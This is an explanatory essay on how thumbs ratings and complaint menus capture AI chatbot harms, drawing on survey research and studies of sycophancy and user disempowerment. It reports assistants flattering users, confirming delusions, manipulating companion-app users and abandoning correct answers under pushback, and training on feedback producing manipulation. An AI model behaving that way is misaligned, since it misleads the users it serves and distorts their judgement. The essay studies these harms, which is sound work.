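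In late 2025, Awan, Munaf and Noor (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) surveyed 388 people about seven assistants and asked them to describe, in their own words, the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models. Hallucination and content filtering were the most common answers. Some people also named sycophancy, so at least a few users will complain about it without a menu to prompt them.

The survey may exaggerate how much people mind filtering. Awan and colleagues put the open questions last so that they would not affect the ratings, so participants had already rated the importance of "censorship/content policy alignment" for each assistant they used, and the idea was fresh in their minds. The sample also came mostly from Reddit forums about technology and from professional networks, and nearly 80% of those with complete data used AI chat daily or almost daily.

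An open text box doesn't guarantee reports of social harm either. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 152 people who had written comments to ChatGPT's developers why they wrote their most recent one. Expressing a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives, behind contributing to AI development, commenting on a particular use, reporting bugs and suggesting features, even though OpenAI had publicly invited reports of harm and the form had a checkbox for it. Cooper and Zafiroglu blame the form's design for this focus on performance. Their survey can't establish that, because it didn't compare different forms, and people may run into more bugs than ethical problems.

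Researchers who read conversations themselves can use categories that users may not think of. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) sorted 10,314 instances of harmful behaviour by companion chatbots. Its manipulation category covered chatbots that subtly influence users' thoughts, feelings or actions, for example through emotional blackmail, deception or pressure to make in-app purchases. With Replika's reactions, a user could record these only as a downvote, "Offensive" or "Meaningless".

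### How a list steers the answer

Survey research suggests that when people can't find their complaint on a list, few will write their own, even if they're allowed to. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested this in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). They asked some Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country. They asked others the same question but listed four problems that people rarely mention: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. The interviewer said they could name a different problem if they preferred.

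Only 2.4% of the people who got the open question named one of the four problems, but 60% of those who got the list chose one, even though the question invited them to name something else. Many seem to have taken the list as a guide to the kind of answer the interviewer wanted.

Schuman and Scott also found a weakness in open questions. When they asked people to name the most important national or world events or changes of the previous fifty years, fewer than 2% mentioned the invention of the computer, but about 30% chose it when it was on a list. Many people apparently thought it important but did not think of it as an "event" until they saw it listed. A complaint menu that lists manipulation could similarly remind users that they can complain about it.

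Surveys are an imperfect comparison for AI products because survey participants have agreed to answer questions, whereas a ChatGPT user can close the menu. A poor list of options may therefore lead some users to report nothing and others to choose the wrong category.

In an invented example, an assistant praises a bad business plan, and 100 users realise the praise is undeserved and press thumbs down. The complaint menu has no option for flattery, so 45 users choose "Style or tone", 25 choose "Incorrect or incomplete", 10 choose "Other", and 20 close the menu. The people at the company who work on style see only the 45 complaints, mixed in with thousands about long answers and emojis. If they respond by making the assistant sound less gushing, it may still endorse bad plans.

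The order of the options also affects how often people choose each one. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin showed this in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987), in which people picked the most desirable qualities in a child from a printed card. People chose a quality more often when it was near the top of the card than when it was near the bottom. Krosnick and Alwin's explanation is that many people stop once they find an acceptable answer, and an annoyed user of an AI product has even less reason to read to the end.

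Options that need an extra tap are at a greater disadvantage than options low in the list. TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* described a 2024 test in which ChatGPT showed some users a few reasons directly and kept the full form behind "More options". If safety complaints were on the second screen, a fall in their number might only mean that fewer people had opened it. A company can remove much of the effect of order by shuffling the options for each user, but this doesn't help an option that most people never see.

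An "Other" option prevents some false answers, but it works best with a text box that somebody reads. Without text, the company learns only that the menu was inadequate. Some forms steer people away from "Other". Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content* tells users to choose the closest category on the company's report form if they are unsure. That helps to get each report to a reviewer, and the form also has space for a description. But if a company counts only the categories, it will record new kinds of harm under existing ones.

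Menus also differ in how many reasons a person can give. Amazon's design guidance, Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, allows either checkboxes for several reasons or a list from which the user picks one. It recommends asking few follow-up questions because the answers help the product team and not the user directly. MobileAction's *Give feedback on responses* describes a complete one-choice menu for a marketing company's AI assistant. Users can pick errors and omissions, an answer that missed the request, technical trouble, a safety or legal problem, "Style or tone", or a catch-all option.

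In the KAIST data, participants selected 522 reasons for complaining about 377 answers. If the menu had allowed only one reason per answer, at least 145 of those selections, or 28%, would have been lost. The loss might have been greatest for the rarest complaints. Participants selected unethical or harmful content four times, and in more than half of those cases they also said that ChatGPT had misunderstood what they wanted. With only one choice, some of those four complaints could easily have been recorded as misunderstandings instead.

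Checkboxes can also miss problems, because people may tick the first box that fits and stop. Jolene Smyth and colleagues (2006) found in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* that people selected more items when they had to answer yes or no to each one. Seven yes-or-no questions after every bad answer would drive most users away, but a company could ask only a small random sample of users.

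Social networks have used similar menus for much longer. In *What Is a Flag For?* (2016), Kate Crawford and Tarleton Gillespie studied the buttons for reporting posts and videos, known as flags. They argue that flags severely limit what users can express, because a complaint has to fit a category the platform has chosen, with little room to say how serious the problem is or why someone might defend the post. The platform can then point to flags as evidence that its users wanted something removed, even though nobody outside the platform can see how many people complained or what they meant.

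Part of this applies to AI products, where users also complain alone and can't see what others have reported. But Crawford and Gillespie were writing about decisions to remove content that other people had posted. A complaint about an AI answer may affect how a model answers millions of people, so miscategorising it may do more damage than a wrong decision about one video.

### Harms that never become reports

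Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later worked as a consultant for Instagram, compared what users had experienced with what they reported. He emailed the results to Mark Zuckerberg in 2021, and the email became public when Béjar testified to the US Senate in 2023. He wrote that 51% of Instagram users said they'd had a bad or harmful experience in the previous week. Only 1% of those people had reported it, and Instagram had taken down the content in 2% of the reported cases.

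For a million users, these figures mean 510,000 people with a bad experience, about 5,100 reports and roughly 100 removals. Anyone who judged Instagram by its reports would have missed 99% of the people affected. The low number of removals suggests that the reporting system offered little to most people who wanted help. It doesn't by itself show that the reviewers made mistakes, because some of the experiences didn't break Instagram's rules.

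Béjar had seen the effect of missing options in his earlier job, as the radio programme Radiolab recounts in *The Trust Engineers* (2015). Facebook users were reporting large numbers of harmless photos for offences such as nudity or hate speech. Many of them were in the pictures and disliked how they looked, but the form had no option for that. Their reports reflected real distress but were useless as a measure of nudity. Facebook then added reasons such as embarrassment and helped people ask a friend to take the photo down.

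An AI product may have a wider gap between harm and reports than Instagram did. People who receive an insult or an unwanted sexual message usually know it. But if an assistant talks someone into a bad decision, they may believe it was their own idea, and then they would not appear even in a survey like the one Béjar cited.

### Where a complaint goes

Companies disclose little about what happens after a user presses "Submit". OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review the websites and other content that people report, and may apply filters to stop ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. Google has "specially trained teams" review feedback about Gemini, partly because the law sometimes requires it. Microsoft (2026) says its "operations teams" handle feedback about the consumer version of Copilot. None of these descriptions explains which complaints go to which people, or whether a complaint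 about tone ever reaches someone who works on safety.

The category a user picks probably affects where the complaint goes, because sorting by label takes far less work than reading every conversation. This is an inference, but the separate forms support it. OpenAI's *Report Content* asks people who report illegal material to name the specific law if they can, and warns that OpenAI may not be able to act without enough information. Only a reviewer with some legal knowledge could use that answer. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* separates requests to remove illegal content from safety problems, which people should email to the company in enough detail for staff to reproduce them. But Anthropic also directs people to the thumbs-down button for answers that are "potentially inaccurate, biased or harmful", according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. The same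 button therefore collects complaints about wrong dates and about serious harm, and the company must separate them afterwards.

Clear categories can also make complaints more useful for training. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI trained reward models on answers that ChatGPT users had marked as untrue, along with further comparisons, which helped GPT-4 make up fewer facts than GPT-3.5. Engineers could collect these examples because users could report that an answer was false. They would have had a harder time finding examples of flattery among complaints about style.

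The label "Style or tone" is the most likely to hide a serious complaint. Users could choose it for an answer with too many bullet points or for an assistant that makes them feel guilty for ending a chat. If a company sends both complaints to the people who edit the model's writing, they may treat the second as a matter of taste. No company has described its routing in enough detail to show whether this happens. OpenAI has a language model read conversations for corrections, which might catch the problem if the model doesn't rely on the label alone and recognises the manipulation.

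In the Microsoft 365 version of Copilot, Microsoft records a thumbs-up or thumbs-down immediately but records nothing else until the user presses "Submit". People who abandon the second screen leave only a rating, with no reason, prompt or answer to examine. If they submit feedback at work, their employer's administrator can see it along with their name. That may discourage someone from explaining that they had asked Copilot for advice about a difficult boss.

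Users rarely learn what became of their complaint. Among the 152 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey who had written comments, only 11% had received a reply or update from OpenAI, though nearly all of those were satisfied with it. Almost half of the 152 neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had dealt with their concern. Users therefore have little chance to learn that they chose an unhelpful category and choose a better one next time.

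### Would a "manipulative" option help?

The simplest remedy is to add the missing reason to the menu. Users could then choose "manipulative" for complaints they now probably file under style, safety or "Other". The option would also remind them that manipulation is a valid complaint, as Schuman and Scott's list reminded people of the computer. Even a few reports could help, because engineers could read those conversations and look for similar ones that nobody had reported.

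The main difficulty with a manipulation option is that many users would also press it for other reasons. An assistant that says a user's favourite politician lied, or that a vaccine is safe, might strike that user as manipulative. Google already reminds users of its Gemini Notebook that content they disagree with isn't always a violation of its rules. Crawford and Gillespie describe organised groups that flagged material they opposed to get it taken down. A group could use a manipulation option in the same way.

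Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations contain manipulation. Users recognise it in 50 of these, and 10% of those users choose the new "manipulative" option, which produces five correct reports. The other 995 cases go unreported. In another 20,000 conversations, the user strongly disagrees with an honest answer, and 0.5% of these users also choose "manipulative", which produces 100 incorrect reports. These numbers are invented, but some imbalance like this is likely whenever disagreement with honest answers is far more common than manipulation that users notice.

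The value of 105 reports, only five of them correct, depends on how the company uses them. A reviewer could read them all in a few days and find five cases that might otherwise have stayed hidden. But using the reports directly as a reward could do harm, because training would mostly penalise honest answers that users disliked. The model would learn to disagree less, so an option meant to catch manipulation would make it more sycophantic.

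More concrete wording might reduce the confusion. "It pressured me", "It agreed with me too easily" and "It tried to stop me leaving" describe things a user can observe, whereas "manipulative" requires a judgement about the assistant's methods. A company could show different wordings to randomly chosen users and have trained reviewers read the conversations to see which wording led users to report the most real cases. The reviewers would also need to read unreported conversations, because the reported ones would show only how often reports were correct, not how much manipulation they missed.

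Better wording can't help users report influence they never notice, and some people approve of conversations that distort their judgement. Others recognise what happened only later, perhaps when a friend questions a decision. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT users couldn't change their feedback after submitting it, so an early thumbs up would stand. Letting people revise a rating or report an old conversation would catch some of these cases, but only if users remembered to go back to the conversation.

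### What laws and app stores require

App stores and regulators have some say over report forms, but they focus on illegal or offensive content. Google Play's policy on AI-generated content, which took effect in early 2024, requires apps that generate such content to let users report offensive material without leaving the app. Developers are supposed to use the reports to improve their filters and moderation. The policy doesn't prescribe a list of reasons for reporting, so an app with a single "Report offensive content" button could comply without giving users any way to complain about flattery.

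The European Union's Digital Services Act has more detailed requirements. Article 16 requires companies that host content to let anyone notify them of material that the person considers illegal. Their forms must make it easy to explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location and confirm that the report is in good faith. OpenAI follows this pattern closely in its web form. It asks for web addresses and an explanation, requires a statement of good faith and promises to confirm receipt. Anthropic warns that it may stop processing reports from people who often send "manifestly unfounded" ones, a policy that resembles Article 23 of the same law.

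The act applies most clearly to content that users store or publish, such as a shared chat or a customised chatbot. It is less clear whether a model's answer to one person in a private chat counts as hosted content. Even if it does, flattering someone or encouraging them to rely on a chatbot is usually legal, so a form for illegal content would be the wrong place to report such behaviour.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the act complain to a national authority. Companies must also collect and analyse performance data after releasing systems that the act classes as high-risk, and Frik and colleagues suggest that user feedback could help with this. But none of these provisions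 requires companies to list manipulation on their complaint menus, so users may have no option to report it within the chatbot.

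## Harmful answers that users rate well

A better complaint menu helps only when users want to complain, and some harmful answers get a thumbs up. This usually happens because the user can't see the error, enjoys the answer or doesn't feel the harm until later.

Users can miss an error when it is an omission. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to summarise a lease, and the summary leaves out a clause about a long notice period. The summary looks clear and complete, and the tenant is unlikely to notice the missing clause because they wanted to avoid reading the lease.

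People may also enjoy an answer even when they could see what is wrong with it. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding after an argument, and the assistant praises him for setting a boundary. He knows the assistant has heard only his side, but he likes being told he was right.

Delayed harms are different because the answer itself may be faultless. A student has an assistant solve every maths exercise for a term. Each solution is correct and saves an hour, so the student has good reason to press thumbs up, but then does worse in the exam for lack of practice.

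A company would need different methods to find these failures. A lawyer comparing the summary with the lease would spot the missing clause straight away, but a mathematician checking the student's solutions would find nothing wrong.

### Three kinds of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, provides the most detailed evidence from a deployed product. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

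A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient. Any doctor could disempower a patient, because the doctor controls the prescription and much of what the patient knows, but this potential does no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

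| Kind of potential | What it means | Moderate case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant could leave the user with false beliefs | It validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms delusions or makes information up |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements over to the assistant | The user regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person | The user systematically relies on it to judge right and wrong |
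| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different parts of life |

One conversation can involve all three. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. Claude might confirm the suspicion without question, tell the user to put self-protection before communication, and then draft a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged.

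Claude Haiku 4.5 removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as debugging, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's grade. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since grading a moderate case as mild counts as agreement.

Sharma and colleagues first applied this method to 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations, for value judgement distortion in one in 2,100, and for action distortion in one in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, appearing in roughly 8% of them.

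The false beliefs usually came from the user. A user would propose a theory, for instance that colleagues and government agencies were watching them, and Claude would reply with words such as "CONFIRMED". The user then built on the theory and asked again.

### How users rated these conversations

Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues used them to study approval and changes over time. Their sample contained 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 43,000 from each month except the last, which was incomplete. Thumbs up made up 79.8% of the ratings.

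The paper compares this baseline with the approval share in several groups. It plots the results without giving exact figures for each group, but the direction of each difference is clear.

| Group of rated conversations | Approval share |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, for each of the three kinds | Above the baseline |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above the baseline |
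| Signs that the user had judged against their own values | Well below the baseline |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below the baseline |

The first row is not below the baseline, although we would expect it to be if users had noticed the disempowerment potential and disliked it. The pattern was consistent when Sharma and colleagues looked at each topic separately, so the result doesn't come only from people rating more generously when they discuss topics such as relationships.

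The last two rows seem to show the same delayed harm as the maths example. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then returned to the chat and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They knew how the advice had turned out by the time they gave a rating. People with false beliefs mostly kept believing them, so they had no reason to be dissatisfied.

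Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the groups. They often recognised actions against a user's values by expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are likely to press thumbs down. Signs of a false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to go with a thumbs up. The last row leaves out anyone who sent a disastrous message and never returned to the chat, so its low approval shows only how people rate advice they already regret.

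The comparison has other limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user who discussed a divorce might have liked the sympathy or the list of lawyers' questions and not the verdict on their spouse. Users also didn't rate any alternative answers, and they might have given even better ratings to a version of Claude that helped them think for themselves.

Timing may account for a little of the difference. Both approval and the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the period, so more of those conversations came from months when users rated everything more highly. If such conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would raise their approval share by a little under one percentage point.

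### Why these conversations take up more of the feedback

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued over several months. If a new model were the only cause, the researchers would have expected a sudden jump.

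Users also rated more conversations about risky topics such as mental health and relationships. This can't fully explain the rise in disempowerment potential, which also occurred within those topics. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations.

Another possible cause is that better models make fewer basic errors, so other problems make up a larger share of the feedback. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 200 complaints about broken code and 40 cases of disempowerment potential. If a better model prevents 100 of the complaints, 900 rated conversations remain, and the same 40 cases rise from 4.0% to 4.4% of the total.

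Consistent with this explanation, software development made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations, and overall approval rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025. But the effect is probably too small to explain a sharp rise by itself. If approval rose only because users submitted fewer complaints, the lost complaints would amount to just under a tenth of all ratings, about as many as in the example.

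Even a small effect could mislead a company that judges progress by its approval share. As obvious errors disappear, the approval share rises, and a larger fraction of the remaining problems are ones that users don't complain about.

Sharma and colleagues also compared each topic's popularity with its disempowerment potential. In months when mental health and psychology made up a larger share of the ratings, disempowerment potential within that topic was also higher, with a correlation of 0.92. Users may be seeking out such conversations, but both figures rose over the same year, so they would be strongly correlated even if neither affected the other.

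### Would a reward model favour these answers?

Thumbs ratings are only one of several signals a company can use to train a reward model, so a bias in the ratings may not carry over to the model. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a reward model (they call it a preference model) about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that each ended with an opportunity for a disempowering answer, such as the user pleading with the AI to make a decision for them. To find the conversations most likely to produce such an answer, they told Claude Haiku 4.5 to be as validating and directive as possible and kept the 360 in which it most often gave one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 answers to each of the 360, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each answer supported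 disempowerment.

The researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model scores N answers to the same prompt and the method selects the one with the highest score. When N is 1, the reward model has no influence. As N grows to 32, there are more answers to select from, so the scores have more effect. If the reward model gave disempowering answers higher scores, the method would select them more often as N increased.

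The reward model did not substantially favor or disfavor disempowering answers. The researchers compared it with two artificial judges, one that always picked a disempowering answer and one that always avoided them, and it matched neither pattern.

User ratings alone suggest that training would encourage disempowering answers, but this reward model gave them no clear advantage. It also did little to discourage them, so a model that already gives such answers fairly often may continue to do so after training on these scores.

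The reward model did prefer the disempowering answer in some individual cases. In one, a user with a report due at five hadn't eaten by early afternoon and begged the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer told the user to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other gave much the same advice but added that the user knew their situation best, and asked what sounded more doable. The reward model scored the first answer 0.838 and the second −0.139.

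Many people in that position would prefer the first answer for good reasons. The example shows how hard it is to decide which answers are harmful, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their automated judge was inconsistent. It sometimes rated two answers differently when they had no apparent difference, or when they gave the same advice but one included a phrase such as "but you know best".

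The test prompts were also artificial and unusually tempting. Choosing among 32 finished answers puts less pressure on a model than full training. In simulations with user feedback, full training has produced outright manipulation.

### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Ratings from a product can't show how the same people would have reacted to a different answer. Experiments can come closer to showing this because researchers randomly assign which answer each person gets.

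*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The 2025 preprint of the same name described two of them, with 1,604 people.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read either a sycophantic answer that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. The second experiment also varied whether participants thought the answer came from an AI or a human, although an AI had written every answer.

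In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The model either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' ratings | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, human or AI label (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
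|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller but in the same direction when people discussed their own conflicts. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. In these letters, 75% of those who had received disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

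Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They liked the answers and failed to see what was wrong with them. In the second experiment, sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective.

The first experiment also compared a warm, humanlike style with a neutral, machinelike one. Style did not significantly affect whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. A company that responds to complaints about flattery by making its assistant sound less gushing, as in the business plan example, may therefore leave the assistant's advice just as harmful.

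The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so some of the difference in ratings may come from people's dislike of criticism. They had tried neutral answers, but participants often took these as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Participants either had regular conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or were in a control group without an AI. For the neutral AI, a second model call removed any affirming language from the answers. The researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

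People who used the sycophantic AI consistently found their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one did, and they also felt better afterwards. But during the study, they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They spent about as much time with other people as the neutral AI's users did, so the sycophantic AI seems to have affected how they felt about that time.

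This is a small difference on an exploratory measure, but a feedback button under each answer would not detect this kind of harm. No user could identify which of the twelve sessions had made their friends seem less understanding, so a user might sincerely press thumbs up in all twelve.

The comparison with a neutral AI also qualifies Cheng and colleagues' findings. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. The two teams asked different questions, so the results don't contradict each other. But some of the effect in the earlier experiments may have come from the disapproving AI making people more willing to apologise, rather than from the sycophantic AI making them less willing.

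In a third set of experiments, making a model more sycophantic did not increase users' approval of it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to be objective, one to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and one given no such instructions. 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions.

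| Version | Correct answers after a user repeatedly pushed back | How people rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lower on respect and satisfaction than every other version, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

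Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. A company that chose among these versions by satisfaction would reject the objective version, which was the most accurate. It would also have little reason to prefer the ordinary version to the strongly sycophantic one, even though the sycophantic version gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

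Naveed and Fain caution that this doesn't mean people knowingly preferred wrong answers. They measured accuracy in separate automated tests, and the policy questions had no single correct answer. Their instructions also changed tone along with agreement, so people may have objected to the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement. In a second experiment, 198 people used the four versions to improve emails they had written. The final emails were similar in quality, so the objective version, which had received lower approval in the discussions, had no measurable advantage on this task. However, the emails were fairly easy, which left little room for better feedback to help.

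### When users want support or direction

An AI company could reply that many of these users got what they asked for. In the Claude conversations, people asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their own judgement rather than being passively manipulated. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also distinguish deference from disempowerment, since a patient who follows a doctor's advice may be acting entirely in line with their own values.

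Other users want comfort more than advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users, including a mental health professional, who welcomed its affirming style. Some linked that style to principles of psychotherapy. Another user warned that constant validation encourages people to withdraw from friends who are trying to help.

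The strongest evidence that people choose sycophantic AI deliberately comes from an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 500 people tried all three kinds of AI and then picked one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have chosen it because they felt understood, rather than for the quality of its advice.

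Choosing to use an AI can also change how people judge its answers. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), AI support outscored human support mainly among participants who had asked for an AI. A language model's assessment showed no difference in empathy between the answers given to people who had wanted an AI and those given to people who had wanted a human. High ratings may therefore partly reflect who chose to use the product, not just the answers themselves.

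Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued in a July 2026 letter to *Science* that making assistants less agreeable might also make them seem less empathetic (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). Meng also questioned using strangers' opinions as a standard, since people flatter each other too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that the right comparison depends on the role the user expects the AI to play. People may treat the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider.

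A thumbs up or down doesn't show which of these users made an informed choice. A thumbs up from the hungry user who wanted someone to decide for them looks the same as one from a user who now believes that colleagues are spying on them. The hungry user knew what they were asking for, but the other user can't have knowingly accepted a false belief, because they think it is true. For users who acted on advice and regretted it, the conversation shows that their first reaction didn't last.

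Most of the conversations with disempowerment potential fall between these cases, with no sign of what the user did next or how they later felt about it. The choice among three AIs doesn't provide this information, because participants chatted only briefly with each one and weren't told about the possible effects on their social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether people would choose differently if the product labelled the sycophantic style or warned them about those effects.

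## How reliable ratings and comments are

A rating can fail as a measurement of an answer in three ways. It may not be repeatable, meaning the same person would rate the same answer differently on another day. Different people may disagree about the answer. Or the rating may not be valid, meaning it doesn't track the quality the company wants to measure, such as accuracy.

Ratings can be unanimous and repeatable without showing whether an answer is accurate. If an assistant gives the wrong boiling point for a chemical in a clear, friendly answer, a hundred users might all press thumbs up, and do so again a week later, because none of them knows the right figure.

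Researchers need a way to discount agreement that comes from luck. Suppose two reviewers each call 80% of answers good, but choose them at random. They will both say "good" 64% of the time and both say "bad" 4% of the time, so they will agree on 68% of the answers without having read any of them. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

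If the two reviewers actually agree on 76% of the answers, kappa is 0.08 / 0.32, or 0.25. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, can also account for how far apart two ratings are, so four stars against five counts as a smaller disagreement than one star against five.

### Star ratings on eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to train a translation system on ratings from eBay's customers. Customers shopping in Spanish saw product titles that software had translated from English. Hovering over a title showed them the original and five stars for rating the translation. The researchers collected 148,000 ratings of about 69,000 titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

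Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the same translations. Their average ratings had no correlation with the customers' ratings (−0.05). But the experts also barely agreed with each other (kappa of 0.12), so even careful customers might not have matched their average. The kappa was low partly because the researchers used a version that treats four stars against five as a complete disagreement.

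Three other annotators had an easier task. They looked at 2,000 of the customers' ratings and said whether they agreed with each one. Their kappa was 0.45, and by majority vote they accepted only 42.3%. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones.

In one example, customers gave the translated title of a packet of bean seeds an average of one star, while the experts gave it 4.66. The low rating may have been justified, because the translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved the word "King" from one variety of bean to another. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that in other cases, customers may have been reacting to the photo, the product or the way their purchase had gone, rather than to the translation.

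Training on the stars didn't help. The researchers measured quality with BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches one written by a person. The original model scored 28.38. After one kind of training on the stars, it scored 28.19, the same score it got when the researchers shuffled the stars at random among the translations. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) treats the eBay logs as a case where noise prevented any learning.

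In another method, the researchers trained the model to imitate only the translations with five stars, but the stars contributed nothing measurable. This training raised the model's score to 34.35, while a random selection of translations raised it to 34.16 and using all of them raised it to 34.47. The model improved because it saw more product titles.

Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with a behavioural signal. When a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the model for words in the translation that matched the search. A score for how well titles matched customers' searches rose to 68, compared with 63 for a model that imitated the same titles without this reward. BLEU hardly changed, at 34.52 against 34.39. Some of the gain in matching was to be expected, because the reward measured almost the same thing as the test. Used alone,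 the reward would have taught the model to write only search terms, so the researchers combined it with ordinary training.

### Would the same person give the same rating again?

The eBay logs couldn't show whether people can rate translations reliably under better conditions. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler tested this in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with university students who knew both German and English. Sixteen students rated translated sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose the better of two translations or said they had no preference. Some translations came up twice, so the researchers could compare each student's first and second judgements.

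| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Five-point rating | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, second time | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Different people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Different people, after adjusting for harsh and generous raters | 0.28 | Not possible |
| Different people, after also removing inconsistent raters | 0.51 (8 people left) | 0.39 (5 people left, no adjustment) |

The students were more consistent with themselves than with each other. They seemed more consistent when they compared two translations, but the groups were too small to establish that. Many found it hard to weigh different kinds of error, or to rate a long sentence that was good apart from one serious mistake. Users judging a long chatbot answer have the same difficulty.

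Removing inconsistent raters greatly improved agreement but excluded half or more of the participants. An AI company would struggle to copy this method because it requires people to rate the same thing twice. Adjusting for a harsh rater requires many ratings from that person. Google's programmers rated about 0.6% of their assistant's replies, so most users of such a product would supply too few ratings for either correction.

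Training on the students' ratings of 800 translations improved BLEU by more than one point, whereas training on 148,000 customer ratings had not improved it. The two experiments used different texts and methods, so reliability may not explain the whole difference. But Kreutzer and colleagues also found that a model predicted translation quality better when it learned from the more reliable kind of rating.

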